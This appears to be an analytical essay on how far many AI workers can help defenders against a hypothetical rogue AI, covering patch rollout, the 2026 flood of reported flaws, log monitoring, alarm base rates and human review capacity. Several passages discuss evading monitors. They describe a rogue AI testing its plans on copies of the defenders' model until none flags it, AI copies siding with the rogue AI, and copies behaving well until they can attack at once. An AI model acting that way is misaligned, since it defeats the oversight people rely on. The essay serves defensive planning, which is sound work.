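At first, finding flaws is the slowest step, and the hospitals fix ten a day. With a hundred times as many AI workers, they fix only 11 a day. Testing speeds up just fivefold because the workers share a limited set of test equipment, and installation doesn't speed up at all because the hospitals still restart their servers on the same nights. After 30 days, the hospitals have fixed 330 flaws, another 1,470 tested fixes are waiting for installation, and 28,200 untested ones are waiting for equipment. Doubling the number of AI workers again wouldn't increase the number of flaws fixed each day, but doubling the number of maintenance windows would double it.

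A hospital can install one fix or a thousand in the same restart, so more fixes don't always mean more installation work. Help Net Security reports that FIRST, an association of security response teams, advises system owners to budget for the number of different products they run, because this affects their workload more than the number of flaws does. In June 2026, FIRST expected the work of code maintainers to roughly double and the load on teams patching live systems to stay steady through the end of the year.

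Bundling more fixes into one update also makes the update more likely to break something. Suppose each fix has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something at a particular hospital, independently of the others. An update with 170 fixes would then have an 84% chance of causing no trouble, but one with 1,411 would have only a 24% chance. If something does break, the hospital may have to remove the entire update, which reopens all 1,411 flaws. To keep the 84% chance with 1,411 fixes, the maker would need to make each fix about eight times less likely to break something. Extra AI workers could help if they have suitable machines to test on.

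### The flood of 2026

Software makers and researchers have put this chain under enormous strain in 2026. The usual measure is the number of CVEs, or entries in a public catalogue of known flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a report in The Register that the count for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. *Antallet sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026) gives the same comparison. *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (Computer Weekly, 2026) gives the 2025 total as 49,972 and reports that FIRST's median forecast for 2026, as of February, was about 59,000. The count somewhat exaggerates the growth in discovery, because two organisations that catalogue flaws expanded their work and added old records.

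Microsoft's fixes show when the flood began. ITHome's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026) gives these monthly totals, which vary a little depending on who counts them:

| Month | Flaws fixed in 2025 | Flaws fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 159 | 112 |
| April | 126 | 165 |
| July | 130 | 622 |
| September | 86 | 974 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 |
| November | 63 | 1,235 |

Microsoft credits AI with much of the increase. In July, Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in one update, compared with 309 a year earlier, and Google fixed 433 in an update to its Chrome browser, compared with 11. Google had found 401 of those itself, as Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports. Large software makers can evidently find far more flaws and release far more fixes than they did a year ago. That supports the optimistic view of the early steps, though these companies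 have far more money and staff than most open-source projects.

Some of the flaws that AI models have found may still be unfixed. Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, but when VulnCheck, a security company, checked Anthropic's public ledger nearly three weeks after it opened, it saw only 27 fixed flaws. The ledger may have been incomplete, since Anthropic also claimed 88 published advisories.

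The best figures on installation come from Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. It uses the American cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The median number of listed flaws an organisation had to fix also rose from 11 to 16.

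Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that its data come from 2025, before the latest AI models. Organisations were already falling behind when Microsoft was fixing about a hundred flaws a month.

Qualys, which sells software for managing flaws, supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. Abbasi (2026) describes the records for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. He counts instances, so one flaw on a thousand machines counts a thousand times. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. Abbasi argues that no incremental investment in staff, tools or process will close the gap. He cites Verizon's suggestion that the data may reveal a "speed of light" for repair, a limit on any process that depends on human triage, maintenance windows and approvals.

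The limit seems less rigid in his own numbers. Total instances rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year. If 27% were still open after four weeks in 2024 and 35% in 2025, organisations closed about 216 million within that time in the first year and 343 million in the second. That is an increase of nearly 60%, but total instances grew by 78%. Qualys also has a commercial interest in concluding that only automation will help, and an automated system that has to wait for the same maintenance window won't finish any sooner.

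### Choosing what to fix first

Defenders can shorten the queue by leaving some flaws for later. An executive at the software company Ivanti notes in Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that only 217 of the roughly 95,000 CVEs published this year by early November appear on CISA's list of exploited flaws. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity said in an August interview with Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year, although the number of CVEs was far higher.

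In June, CISA ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. Agencies have three days to fix flaws in the most dangerous category, according to the security company Tenable. Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026) reports that Microsoft is testing "risk cohorts", which group flaws by the environments they affect. AI copies can work in parallel to check which flaws matter to a particular hospital.

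This approach may be less reliable against a rogue AI than against today's criminals. CISA's list records flaws that attackers have already used. Criminals can ignore most flaws because a few dependable ones are enough and writing exploits takes effort. In the running example, the rogue AI's 55,000 copies could try to exploit flaws that human attackers had never thought worth the effort. A hospital that had deferred those fixes, sensibly at the time, would be exposed.

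### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a series of failures hit large American organisations. A Microsoft 365 outage disrupted email and online meetings for about a day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights, and customers of several large banks had trouble with their services. A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay also failed. According to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), none of the organisations called its failure an attack.

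The claim that hurried security fixes caused some of these failures rests on statements by outsiders and unnamed sources. Forlini reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the NSA and banking outages to botched patches. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said only that she suspected multiple patches were behind the NSA's failure, according to Business Standard's summary of a Financial Times story. The Washington Sun cited three people familiar with private talks who said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing. Stanciuc notes that her outlet had not verified that report.

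The organisations' public explanations were less specific. The NSA described a temporary problem during scheduled routine maintenance, and the FAA blamed instability in its "legacy equipment". Stanciuc cites a Wall Street Journal report that most of the organisations blamed system upgrades that had gone wrong. Those upgrades may or may not have included security fixes. Administration officials said the outages were not connected, but several organisations could still have made similar mistakes separately.

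The evidence that security updates can break things is firmer. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* reports that Microsoft had to send out an emergency patch to repair damage from its large September update. Its October update then stopped some users from adding network printers, which Microsoft corrected in November. These faults show that large updates need careful testing, but not that AI wrote the faulty code.

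Staff have less time to do that testing. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the large updates strain security teams, which often have to check that each one works with their other software. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, and that attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime. A hospital that delays an update to avoid an outage gives an intruder more time.

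### A fix can help the attacker

Releasing a fix starts the race described earlier, because attackers can work out the flaw from it. Attackers now take an average of 24 hours to exploit a vulnerability, down from 72 in 2025, according to a Recorded Future adviser quoted in Business Standard. A repair that takes 43 days is far too slow to stop them. Hiding an important fix in a large update also gives little protection, because the rogue AI could assign about 39 of its 55,000 copies to each of October's 1,411 fixes.

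Releasing a fix can do harm in the short run, because the rogue AI may work out the flaw from it. Suppose the rogue AI has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw without help. If the maker keeps quiet, every machine has the flaw, but the expected share exposed to an attacker who knows about it is only 5%. If the maker releases a fix and the rogue AI works out the flaw from it, every machine without the fix is exposed. On Qualys's 2025 figures, that would be 35% of machines after four weeks.

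The comparison reverses if the rogue AI was likely to find the flaw anyway. If it had a 50% chance of doing so, releasing the fix leaves fewer machines exposed after four weeks than silence does. In this simple case, the break-even chance equals the share of machines that still lack the fix, so faster installation makes more flaws worth fixing. The case for releasing fixes is stronger when both sides run the same model, because they are then more likely to find the same flaws. Makers also have reason not to wait because they can't know which flaws the rogue AI has already found.

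### Changing the chain

Optimists can reply that AI workers can help redesign the process for delivering fixes, starting with automatic updates. A maker can send an update to 1% of machines, watch for failures, and continue only if the machines keep working. AI copies can easily divide the work of watching thousands of different machines for odd behaviour, which reduces the need to predict every failure beforehand. A slower rollout is safer for the hospitals but leaves the last ones to be updated exposed for longer. A Windows machine may also install a patch by itself but still need its owner to restart it.

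AI workers could also rewrite old programs in safer languages. In C, a programmer's mistake can let a program read or write parts of memory it shouldn't. Languages such as Rust rule out most of these mistakes before the program runs. The potential gain is large. CyberScoop lists the five most common weaknesses that Verizon identified among the flaws on CISA's list, and four of them involve unsafe handling of memory. The fifth lets an outsider control a file's name or location, which changing languages wouldn't prevent.

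Different workers can translate different parts of a program, and one successful rewrite makes many future repairs unnecessary. But the new version has to behave like the old one, including any undocumented behavior that users such as hospitals depend on. It then has to be tested and installed like any other update, with a far larger change to check.

The number of newly found flaws could also fall as makers fix the ones that are easiest to find. Steinhauer expects discovery to peak and then decline. Hendrix and Faler cite a report that Linus Torvalds sees signs of a peak in the fixes that AI has prompted. The decline they hope for depends on new code being better than old code. Help Net Security warns that AI assistants also produce throwaway programs whose flaws never reach any public catalogue.

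Automatic updates and safer code will take longest to reach specialised equipment. The Ivanti executive says 44% of the flaws attackers exploited this year are in network edge devices and IT management products, and he recommends protecting these in other ways as well as patching them. If a hospital's scanner can't run the corrected software, more AI workers won't make it compatible. The hospital can disconnect the scanner from the rest of its network or buy a new one.

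## Monitoring networks and investigating intrusions

A hospital that can't update its scanner can still watch the network around it for intruders. Monitoring is easy to divide among AI workers. One can read the scanner's records, another can read the pharmacy computers' records, and a third can check the past hour's logins to a single account, all without waiting for each other. Investigating an alarm is harder to divide, because investigators usually have to follow the intruder's trail one machine at a time.

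### Reading every record

Computers record logins, file changes and network connections in logs. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, assumed that an office with a few tens of machines would produce a million log records a day and have one security officer, who would probably have other duties.

If that office had 40 machines, a hospital with 2,000 would produce about 50 million records a day at the same rate. Reading each one for a second would take almost 14,000 hours, so the hospital would need about 1,700 people just to read its logs. Security teams instead use software to pick out a small share of the records to read, and nobody looks at the rest.

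AI workers could read all of the hospital's logs. Assuming 100 tokens per record, the logs total 5 billion tokens a day. An H100 running a model with 30 billion active parameters at 30% of its top speed could read about 10,000 tokens a second. Six H100s could keep up with the hospital, and the defenders' 100,000 could keep up with about 17,000 hospitals. Modern machines may well log more than Axelsson assumed, but even ten times as many records would take about 60 chips per hospital. Defenders could never afford enough human analysts to monitor on this scale, which is a strong reason to want many AI workers.

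Connecting records takes more compute than reading each one once. A login on Monday may look suspicious only after someone copies a file on Thursday. To notice the connection, an AI worker needs both records in its context, and long contexts greatly reduce the number of copies that a chip can run.

### One attack in a million

Running more monitors catches more of the attacks that leave traces in logs that would otherwise go unread, but it doesn't make any given alarm more likely to be real. If one event in a million belongs to an attack, a monitor that catches every attack but also flags 0.1% of harmless events will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

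In general,

share of alarms that are real = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of events that belong to attacks (the base rate), d is the share of attacks that the monitor detects, and f is the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. The number of monitors doesn't appear in the formula. Twice as many monitors can read twice as many events, but they raise twice as many alarms of both kinds. When attacks are rare, f matters far more than d. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate, which here means one in a million.

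Axelsson used a higher base rate, grouping his million records into 100,000 events of ten records each and assuming two intrusions a day. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real. Cutting detection to 70% would lower that share to 58%. With perfect detection but a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms would be real.

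Axelsson thought that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, though he knew of no such experiments in computer security. Attackers can take advantage of this. He repeats advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

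Real figures can be worse than his. A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's networks. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues in which only 0.01% of one such centre's network alerts came from true attacks, even though software had already picked out those alerts.

### Second and third opinions

Defenders with spare copies can have a second copy check each alarm and a third check the second's work. How much this helps depends on whether the copies make the same mistakes.

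Suppose each check catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events, and the defenders act only when every check flags an event. The table covers a million events, one of which is an attack. In the last column, a tenth of the first check's false alarms come from events that fool every copy, such as a nightly backup that looks like someone stealing patient files.

| Checks | Chance of catching the attack | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms if a tenth are shared |
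|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 81% | 1 | 101 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.001 | 100 |

If the checks' errors are independent, about 45% of alarms are real after two checks and 99.9% after three. If a tenth of the errors are shared, the second check is still worth having because it removes nine in ten false alarms. But fewer than 1% of the alarms left are real, and a third check removes almost none of the remaining false alarms while making the defenders more likely to miss the attack.

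Copies of one model probably share many errors, since they tend to miss the same software flaws. A rogue AI running the same model as the defenders could also test its plan on its own copies and revise it until none of them flagged it.

There is little direct evidence about monitors. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) asked four models to judge whether network alerts were real, using recorded traffic from two public collections. In one set of 35 alerts, each model caught four of the five real attacks. If they all missed the same attack, that would hint at shared errors, because four models that each missed one at random would all miss the same one only 1 time in 125. But five attacks are too few to establish whether the models share errors.

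GPT-5 judged 98% of alerts correctly in a set of 100 and 97% in the set of 35, but these tests are far too small to show whether a model is good enough for the operations centre that Yang and colleagues studied. Only one in 10,000 alerts there was real, compared with half in the larger test set. GPT-5 dismissed all 80 false alarms across the two sets, but a model that wrongly confirmed 3% of false alarms would still have about a 9% chance of doing the same. At the centre, that model would wrongly confirm about 300 false alarms in every 10,000 alerts.

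Checking different evidence may help more than reviewing the same record again. If a nurse's account logs in at 3 a.m., the staff rota shows whether she was working, while rereading the login record a hundred times would not. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) cites a study in which teams of agents that compared email, server and network activity raised substantially fewer false alarms than systems that watched only one source. The improvement may have come from the extra sources, the extra agents or both.

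### Working through the false alarms

Axelsson's problem was partly a shortage of labour, which AI workers can relieve. If the hospital's 50 million daily records make up 5 million events, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 5,000 false alarms a day. At 20 minutes per alarm, human analysts would need more than 1,600 hours to investigate each day's alarms. AI workers can divide this work easily because each alarm is a separate job. If each alarm takes 100,000 tokens, about 160 copies writing 36 tokens a second each could investigate all 5,000 every day, without growing tired of false alarms as people do.

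The investigators also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the 5,000 daily false alarms, the hospital would still face 50 false reports of intrusions a day. That is far fewer, but disconnecting the wrong machine in a hospital can cause harm.

Extra workers help much less within a single investigation. Wang and colleagues describe an AI agent investigating a reconstruction of a 2019 attack by the hacking group APT27. The agent began with a suspicious web request. The address that sent it had later requested a particular file on the server. The server's records showed which program had created that file, and from there the agent traced other programs, one of which had opened an outside connection. A second agent couldn't have started by searching for that program, because nobody yet knew it mattered.

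One early mistake can therefore spoil the rest of an investigation. Jajodia and colleagues also gave agents 25 complete incidents with 229 questions, and found that a leading cause of failure, even for the best models, was missing an answer that later questions depended on. For example, an agent that failed to extract a malicious document from recorded traffic couldn't answer any questions about what the document did.

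### How AI agents have done in tests

AI agents do worse on defensive tests when they have to work out for themselves what to look for.

The incidents in SIABench, a test by Jajodia and colleagues, came from training exercises for junior analysts. The researchers reworded questions that gave too much away. For example, they changed a question about which address had scanned the network to one about whether there was any evidence of scanning. Even so, the agent learned from the questions what to investigate.

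*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) simulated eight attacks on a fictional company, Alpine Ski House, and collected its logs in 57 tables. Each of the 589 test questions gave the agent some details of one alert and asked for a fact connected with another alert, which the agent had to find by querying the tables. A correct answer scored 1, and a wrong answer earned partial credit if it included intermediate findings.

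In APTInvestBench, Wang and colleagues gave agents three leads, only one of which came from the attack. Each agent had to report what the intruder had done and cite records that proved it.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) set the most open-ended task. Agents had to search 75,000 to 135,000 raw Windows log records without guiding questions and flag the exact times of malicious events. The attacks came from recordings of 106 real attack procedures.

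| Test | What the agent starts with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SIABench, alerts | One alert and the recorded traffic | 97–98% judged correctly by GPT-5 |
| SIABench, incidents | Evidence from one attack and a list of questions | 82% of questions answered on average, and 8 of 25 incidents fully solved, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | An alert, a question and 57 tables | 0.606 out of 1 for Claude Opus 4.5 |
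| APTInvestBench | Three leads, one of them real | Enough evidence found for 44% of provable actions, on average across 11 models |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | Raw logs | 3.8% of malicious events flagged by Claude Opus 4.6 |

These results come from different models and scoring rules, so the size of the drop means little. But a drop makes sense, because an agent that judges an alert chooses between two answers, while one that hunts through raw logs has to decide what counts as suspicious.

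Chona and colleagues require a model to find at least half the malicious events for every type of attacker behaviour before it can hunt for threats unsupervised. Claude Opus 4.6 met this threshold for 5 of 13 types, and the other four models met it for none. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that 11 models also failed in more than 880 runs by Simbian, which developed the test.

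Simbian sells AI security software, so it benefits if models look inadequate without extra tools. It says its own system reaches 95% accuracy in working businesses, according to SecurityBrief US. That figure isn't very informative by itself, because if one event in a million is an attack, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9999% accurate.

Scores on such tests can rise quickly. On ExCyTIn-Bench, GPT-4o scored 0.293, less than half of Claude Opus 4.5's score. Newer models may score much higher than 3.8% at hunting, but they would have to improve a great deal before defenders could rely on them to find intruders without leads.

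### When another attempt helps

When Wu and colleagues let GPT-4o try each question up to three times, its score rose from 0.354 to 0.563. However, the agent retried only when the scoring system marked its answer wrong, and the researchers kept its best attempt. Defenders have no such system during a real break-in. A crash can confirm that a worker has found a software flaw, but there is often no equally quick test of a theory about what an intruder did.

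Scores rose steeply as Wu and colleagues increased an agent's limit from 5 steps to 15, then levelled off between 15 and 25. Spending more money may also help only up to a point. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found that doubling one model's budget for defensive questions raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

The APTInvestBench results give a better reason to run several investigations of the same attack. When agents lost access to network logs and had only those from individual machines, the share of the intruder's provable actions that their reports supported fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But the new reports no longer supported 35.5% of the actions that the earlier ones had, even though the remaining logs could still prove them, so they must have supported almost as many other actions instead. Combining several reports might therefore recover more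 of the attack than any single one, although somebody would have to resolve conflicting claims.

### What extra workers can't supply

Wang and colleagues separate the limits of the logs from the limits of the investigator. In their scheme,

share of actions proved in the report = share the logs can prove × share of those for which the agent finds the evidence × share of those it cites properly

More or better workers can raise the second and third terms, but not the first. The product of the second and third averaged 25% across the 11 models. If a hospital's logs contained enough evidence to prove 60% of what an intruder did, agents performing at that average would prove 15%, and even flawless agents would prove only 60%.

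The first term depends on decisions the hospital made before the break-in. It may have kept network logs for only a week, or recorded only a sample of connections to save storage. An intruder who controls a machine can also delete its logs. The hospital can guard against this by sending each record to a separate, well-protected machine as soon as it is written, but this only protects records written after the hospital starts doing so. SIABench doesn't cover missing evidence, because it assumes that all the evidence is intact and available.

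Limited access to data can also slow an investigation. If the trail leads to a software supplier, the hospital's AI workers can draft a request for the supplier's logs in seconds, but the supplier's lawyers may want to know which other customers' data the logs contain. Hospitals could shorten the wait by requiring suppliers to agree in advance to share logs in an emergency.

Workers also need to know what is normal on a particular network. Some monitoring software looks for known signs of attack, which is fairly reliable but tends to miss new methods. Other software flags whatever is unusual. Axelsson points out that this can catch new attacks, but that an attacker may gradually train the system to treat hostile activity as normal. If a rogue AI was already in the hospital's network when the monitors began learning, they would learn its activity as part of what is normal.

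AI workers can learn much of this quickly, since many copies can study months of logs at once and pass their notes to every new copy. But the logs don't contain everything. If a radiographer is moving ten years of scans to a new archive, the transfer may look just like theft, and the quickest way to check whether it is would be to ask her.

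## Human review as a limit on usable AI work

When AI work needs a person's answer or approval, it is limited by how many requests that person can handle. A radiographer can tell one AI worker whether she made a transfer, for example, but she can't answer thousands of such questions a day. Lawful defenders face this limit because they have good reasons to require approval.

### Why people stay in the chain

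Someone has to answer for what a defensive AI does. If it disconnects the wrong server, a hospital may have to cancel operations, and its patients and insurers will want to know who allowed it. Cybernews' *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos* (2026) cites a Reuters report that American regulators are asking banks how they monitor AI agents' decisions, limit the agents' authority and shut them down.

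AI workers also make mistakes that look like good work. In August 2026, researchers at the software company 1Password tested AI-written patches. According to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026), 49.3% of the patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw, and another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved. About 26% were clean, though the AI did significantly better when the researchers gave it more background.

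Defenders may also worry that some of their AI copies will side with the rogue AI. In that case, a second copy of the same model is a poor check on the first, so people have to review some of the work themselves.

### How many AI workers people can supervise

Suppose a person must approve every item an AI worker submits, such as a patch, a flaw report or a request to disconnect a machine. Then

usable AI workers = (reviewers × items each can check per day) ÷ items each AI worker submits per day

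If 500 reviewers each check 20 items a day, they can handle 10,000 items, the daily output of 5,000 AI workers submitting two items each. The defenders in the running example can run 5.5 million copies at the slower setting, so they could use fewer than one in a thousand of them. The rogue AI's 55,000 copies would outnumber the defenders' usable workers by 11 to 1. To use all their copies and still review every item, the defenders would need 550,000 reviewers, and buying more chips wouldn't help.

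The cap is much higher for work that rarely needs approval. If each copy reads logs and raises one alarm for review every 20 days, the same reviewers could supervise 200,000 copies. Defenders could also use spare copies to improve each item before a person sees it. With 5.5 million copies and 10,000 items a day, they could assign 550 copies to each item, although most would probably repeat each other's work.

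### Why delay climbs before the limit

Reviewers can't work at full capacity without long delays, because items arrive unevenly and some take longer to check. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals and checking times,

average time from submission to decision = average checking time ÷ (1 − load)

where load is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. A reviewer who checks 20 items in an eight-hour day spends 24 minutes on each.

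| Load | Average time to a decision, in working hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 48 minutes |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 4 hours |
| 95% | 8 hours |
| 99% | 40 hours |

Going from 90% to 99% gets a tenth more work out of the reviewer and makes everyone wait ten times as long.

Five hundred reviewers who share one queue do far better, because one of them is nearly always about to finish. Even at 99% load, an item would wait only about four minutes for a reviewer. But this works only if any reviewer can check any item, and someone outside a hospital can't approve a change to its image store. Sharing a queue also doesn't help with overload. If the AI workers submit 10,500 items a day, the backlog grows by 500 a day for as long as they keep that pace.

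### Project Glasswing

The best public figures on such a queue come from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and lets selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms review some of these findings. They reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, check whether a fix exists and write a report for the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code. Anthropic sends most of its reports to the maintainers without this outside check.

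The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and a copy of Anthropic's dashboard in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The later figures come from Anthropic's November update of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
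| Reported without the outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic's models added about 91 candidates a day, while maintainers patched about three. By November, the outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and 94.2% of those they reviewed were real.

Anthropic calls human triage and review the rate-limiting step. That explains why so few candidates reach maintainers, but it can't fully explain the shortage of patches. Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reported flaws and patched 12%, so hiring more firms to check candidates would mostly lengthen the maintainers' queue. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies using an Anthropic tool on their own code didn't have to wait for volunteers in another organisation, and they patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus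 4.7, a less capable model.

The figures come from Anthropic, which has a model to promote, and outsiders can't check most of them. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, calls the small number of patches weird and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. About five months into the project, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Anthropic may miss some fixes because maintainers don't always announce them.

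### When good reports fill the queue

The project behind curl, a data-transfer tool, first had trouble with bad reports. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux. He tried bans, but people could open new accounts. Public shaming worked only partly. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

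The junk then faded, but *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes a rise in the number and quality of reports. By May, curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* (2026) that he spent almost all his days verifying reports, judging their importance, writing patches and advisories, and talking to the people who sent the reports. The project refused all reports in July to let the maintainers rest, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In October, about 10 reports a day arrived for several days, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

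On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products under one of its bounty schemes because of a rise in automated reports, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026). Intel also suspended a bounty, but Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026) notes that Intel hasn't confirmed AI reports as the reason. Google still offered money for reports while curl no longer did, which may explain why curl's were better, but AI models were also improving as curl's reports got better.

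Better AI workers don't remove the limit, because a true report takes more work than a false one. A maintainer can close a false report after checking it, but a true one needs a patch and an announcement, and users still have to test and install the patch.

### What one company did when reviewers fell behind

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as before the order. The paper attributes a smaller increase, about 1.46-fold, to AI, based on comparisons between developers in the same months.

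The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. People also looked less closely, as the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

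The company avoided the limit by letting more code through without human review, and the measured harm was small. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. These results are encouraging for ordinary software but are weaker evidence about security, because developers reverse a change when they notice a problem, and security flaws can go unnoticed for years. The study also covers only one company, which hadn't assigned AI tools to developers at random.

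Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate fell below 30% for contributors it calls fleet operators, who seem to be heavy users of AI agents. But people reviewed only about half of those contributors' changes in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole gap.

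### Raising the cap

The most direct remedy is to hire more people. Bank of America's extra contractors were still working there in October, according to ITPro's *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. If they are as productive as the 3,000 staff they joined, they raise the number of usable AI workers by a third. The bank's chief executive expects the work to shrink once the bank has patched the existing flaws. But few hospitals could hire on that scale, so defenders need to get more from each reviewer.

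**Machine-checkable proof.** A project can require every report to include an input that makes the program fail on a clean machine. Reviewers then don't have to work out whether the problem exists, but they still have to judge whether it matters. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes 45 findings from an AI scanner. Five were security flaws and 36 were ordinary bugs, and many of those bugs might have passed such a test. A simple crash test would also reject real flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a missing password check.

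**AI pre-screening.** A second AI can discard weak reports before people see them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 reports are real, roughly the proportion in AISLE's test, and the screen passes 90% of real reports and 10% of false ones. People then check 340 reports instead of 1,000, which raises the cap from 5,000 workers to about 14,700, but the defenders miss 30 real flaws. Pre-screening helps less when the AI workers are more accurate. With Glasswing's much higher share of real findings, the same screen would remove only 146 of 1,000 reports, and 94 of those would be real.

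**Sampling.** If people check a random tenth of the items, the same reviewers can supervise 50,000 AI workers. Sampling is good at revealing common faults. If 1% of patches have the same mistake, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But nine-tenths of the faulty patches still go through unless the defenders stop and recheck the rest. Sampling may work better on AI copies than on human staff, since catching one copy committing sabotage would cast doubt on every copy of that model. Sampling would fail against copies that behaved well until they could all attack at the same time.

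**Approval by risk class.** Human approval can be limited to the most dangerous items. If those are a tenth of the total, the cap again rises to 50,000. curl adopted a version of this on 26 October. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) explains that reports of low or medium severity now go on a public page, where anyone can help. Over 90% of past reports fell below high severity. But attackers can also read about minor flaws before the project fixes them.

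This method also depends on sorting items correctly. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but agreed with the rating for only 1,094. Overrating an item wastes reviewers' time, but underrating it is more dangerous because no person would check it. These figures don't show how often underrating happens.

For some programs, AI workers can use formal verification, which means writing a mathematical proof that the code meets a stated requirement. A small, trusted program can check the proof, so people don't have to read the code line by line, however many AI workers wrote it. People still have to check that the requirement covers what matters. For example, a proof that a hospital's program never reads outside its own memory doesn't show that it gives records only to the right doctors. Writing requirements for old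 programs would also take a lot of expert time, so formal verification seems more useful for small, critical components than for everything a hospital runs.

### What happens without approval

Defenders may have to let AI workers act without human review when an intruder needs only 80 seconds. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested how four models behave in that position, using 40 simulated break-ins for each model. In each break-in, an attacker sent a deceptive email, used a stolen password, moved to another machine and tried to steal data. The defending agent had 15 steps to read records, isolate machines, block web addresses or reset accounts.

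| Model | Break-ins in which it took containment action | Break-ins with at least one wrong action | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

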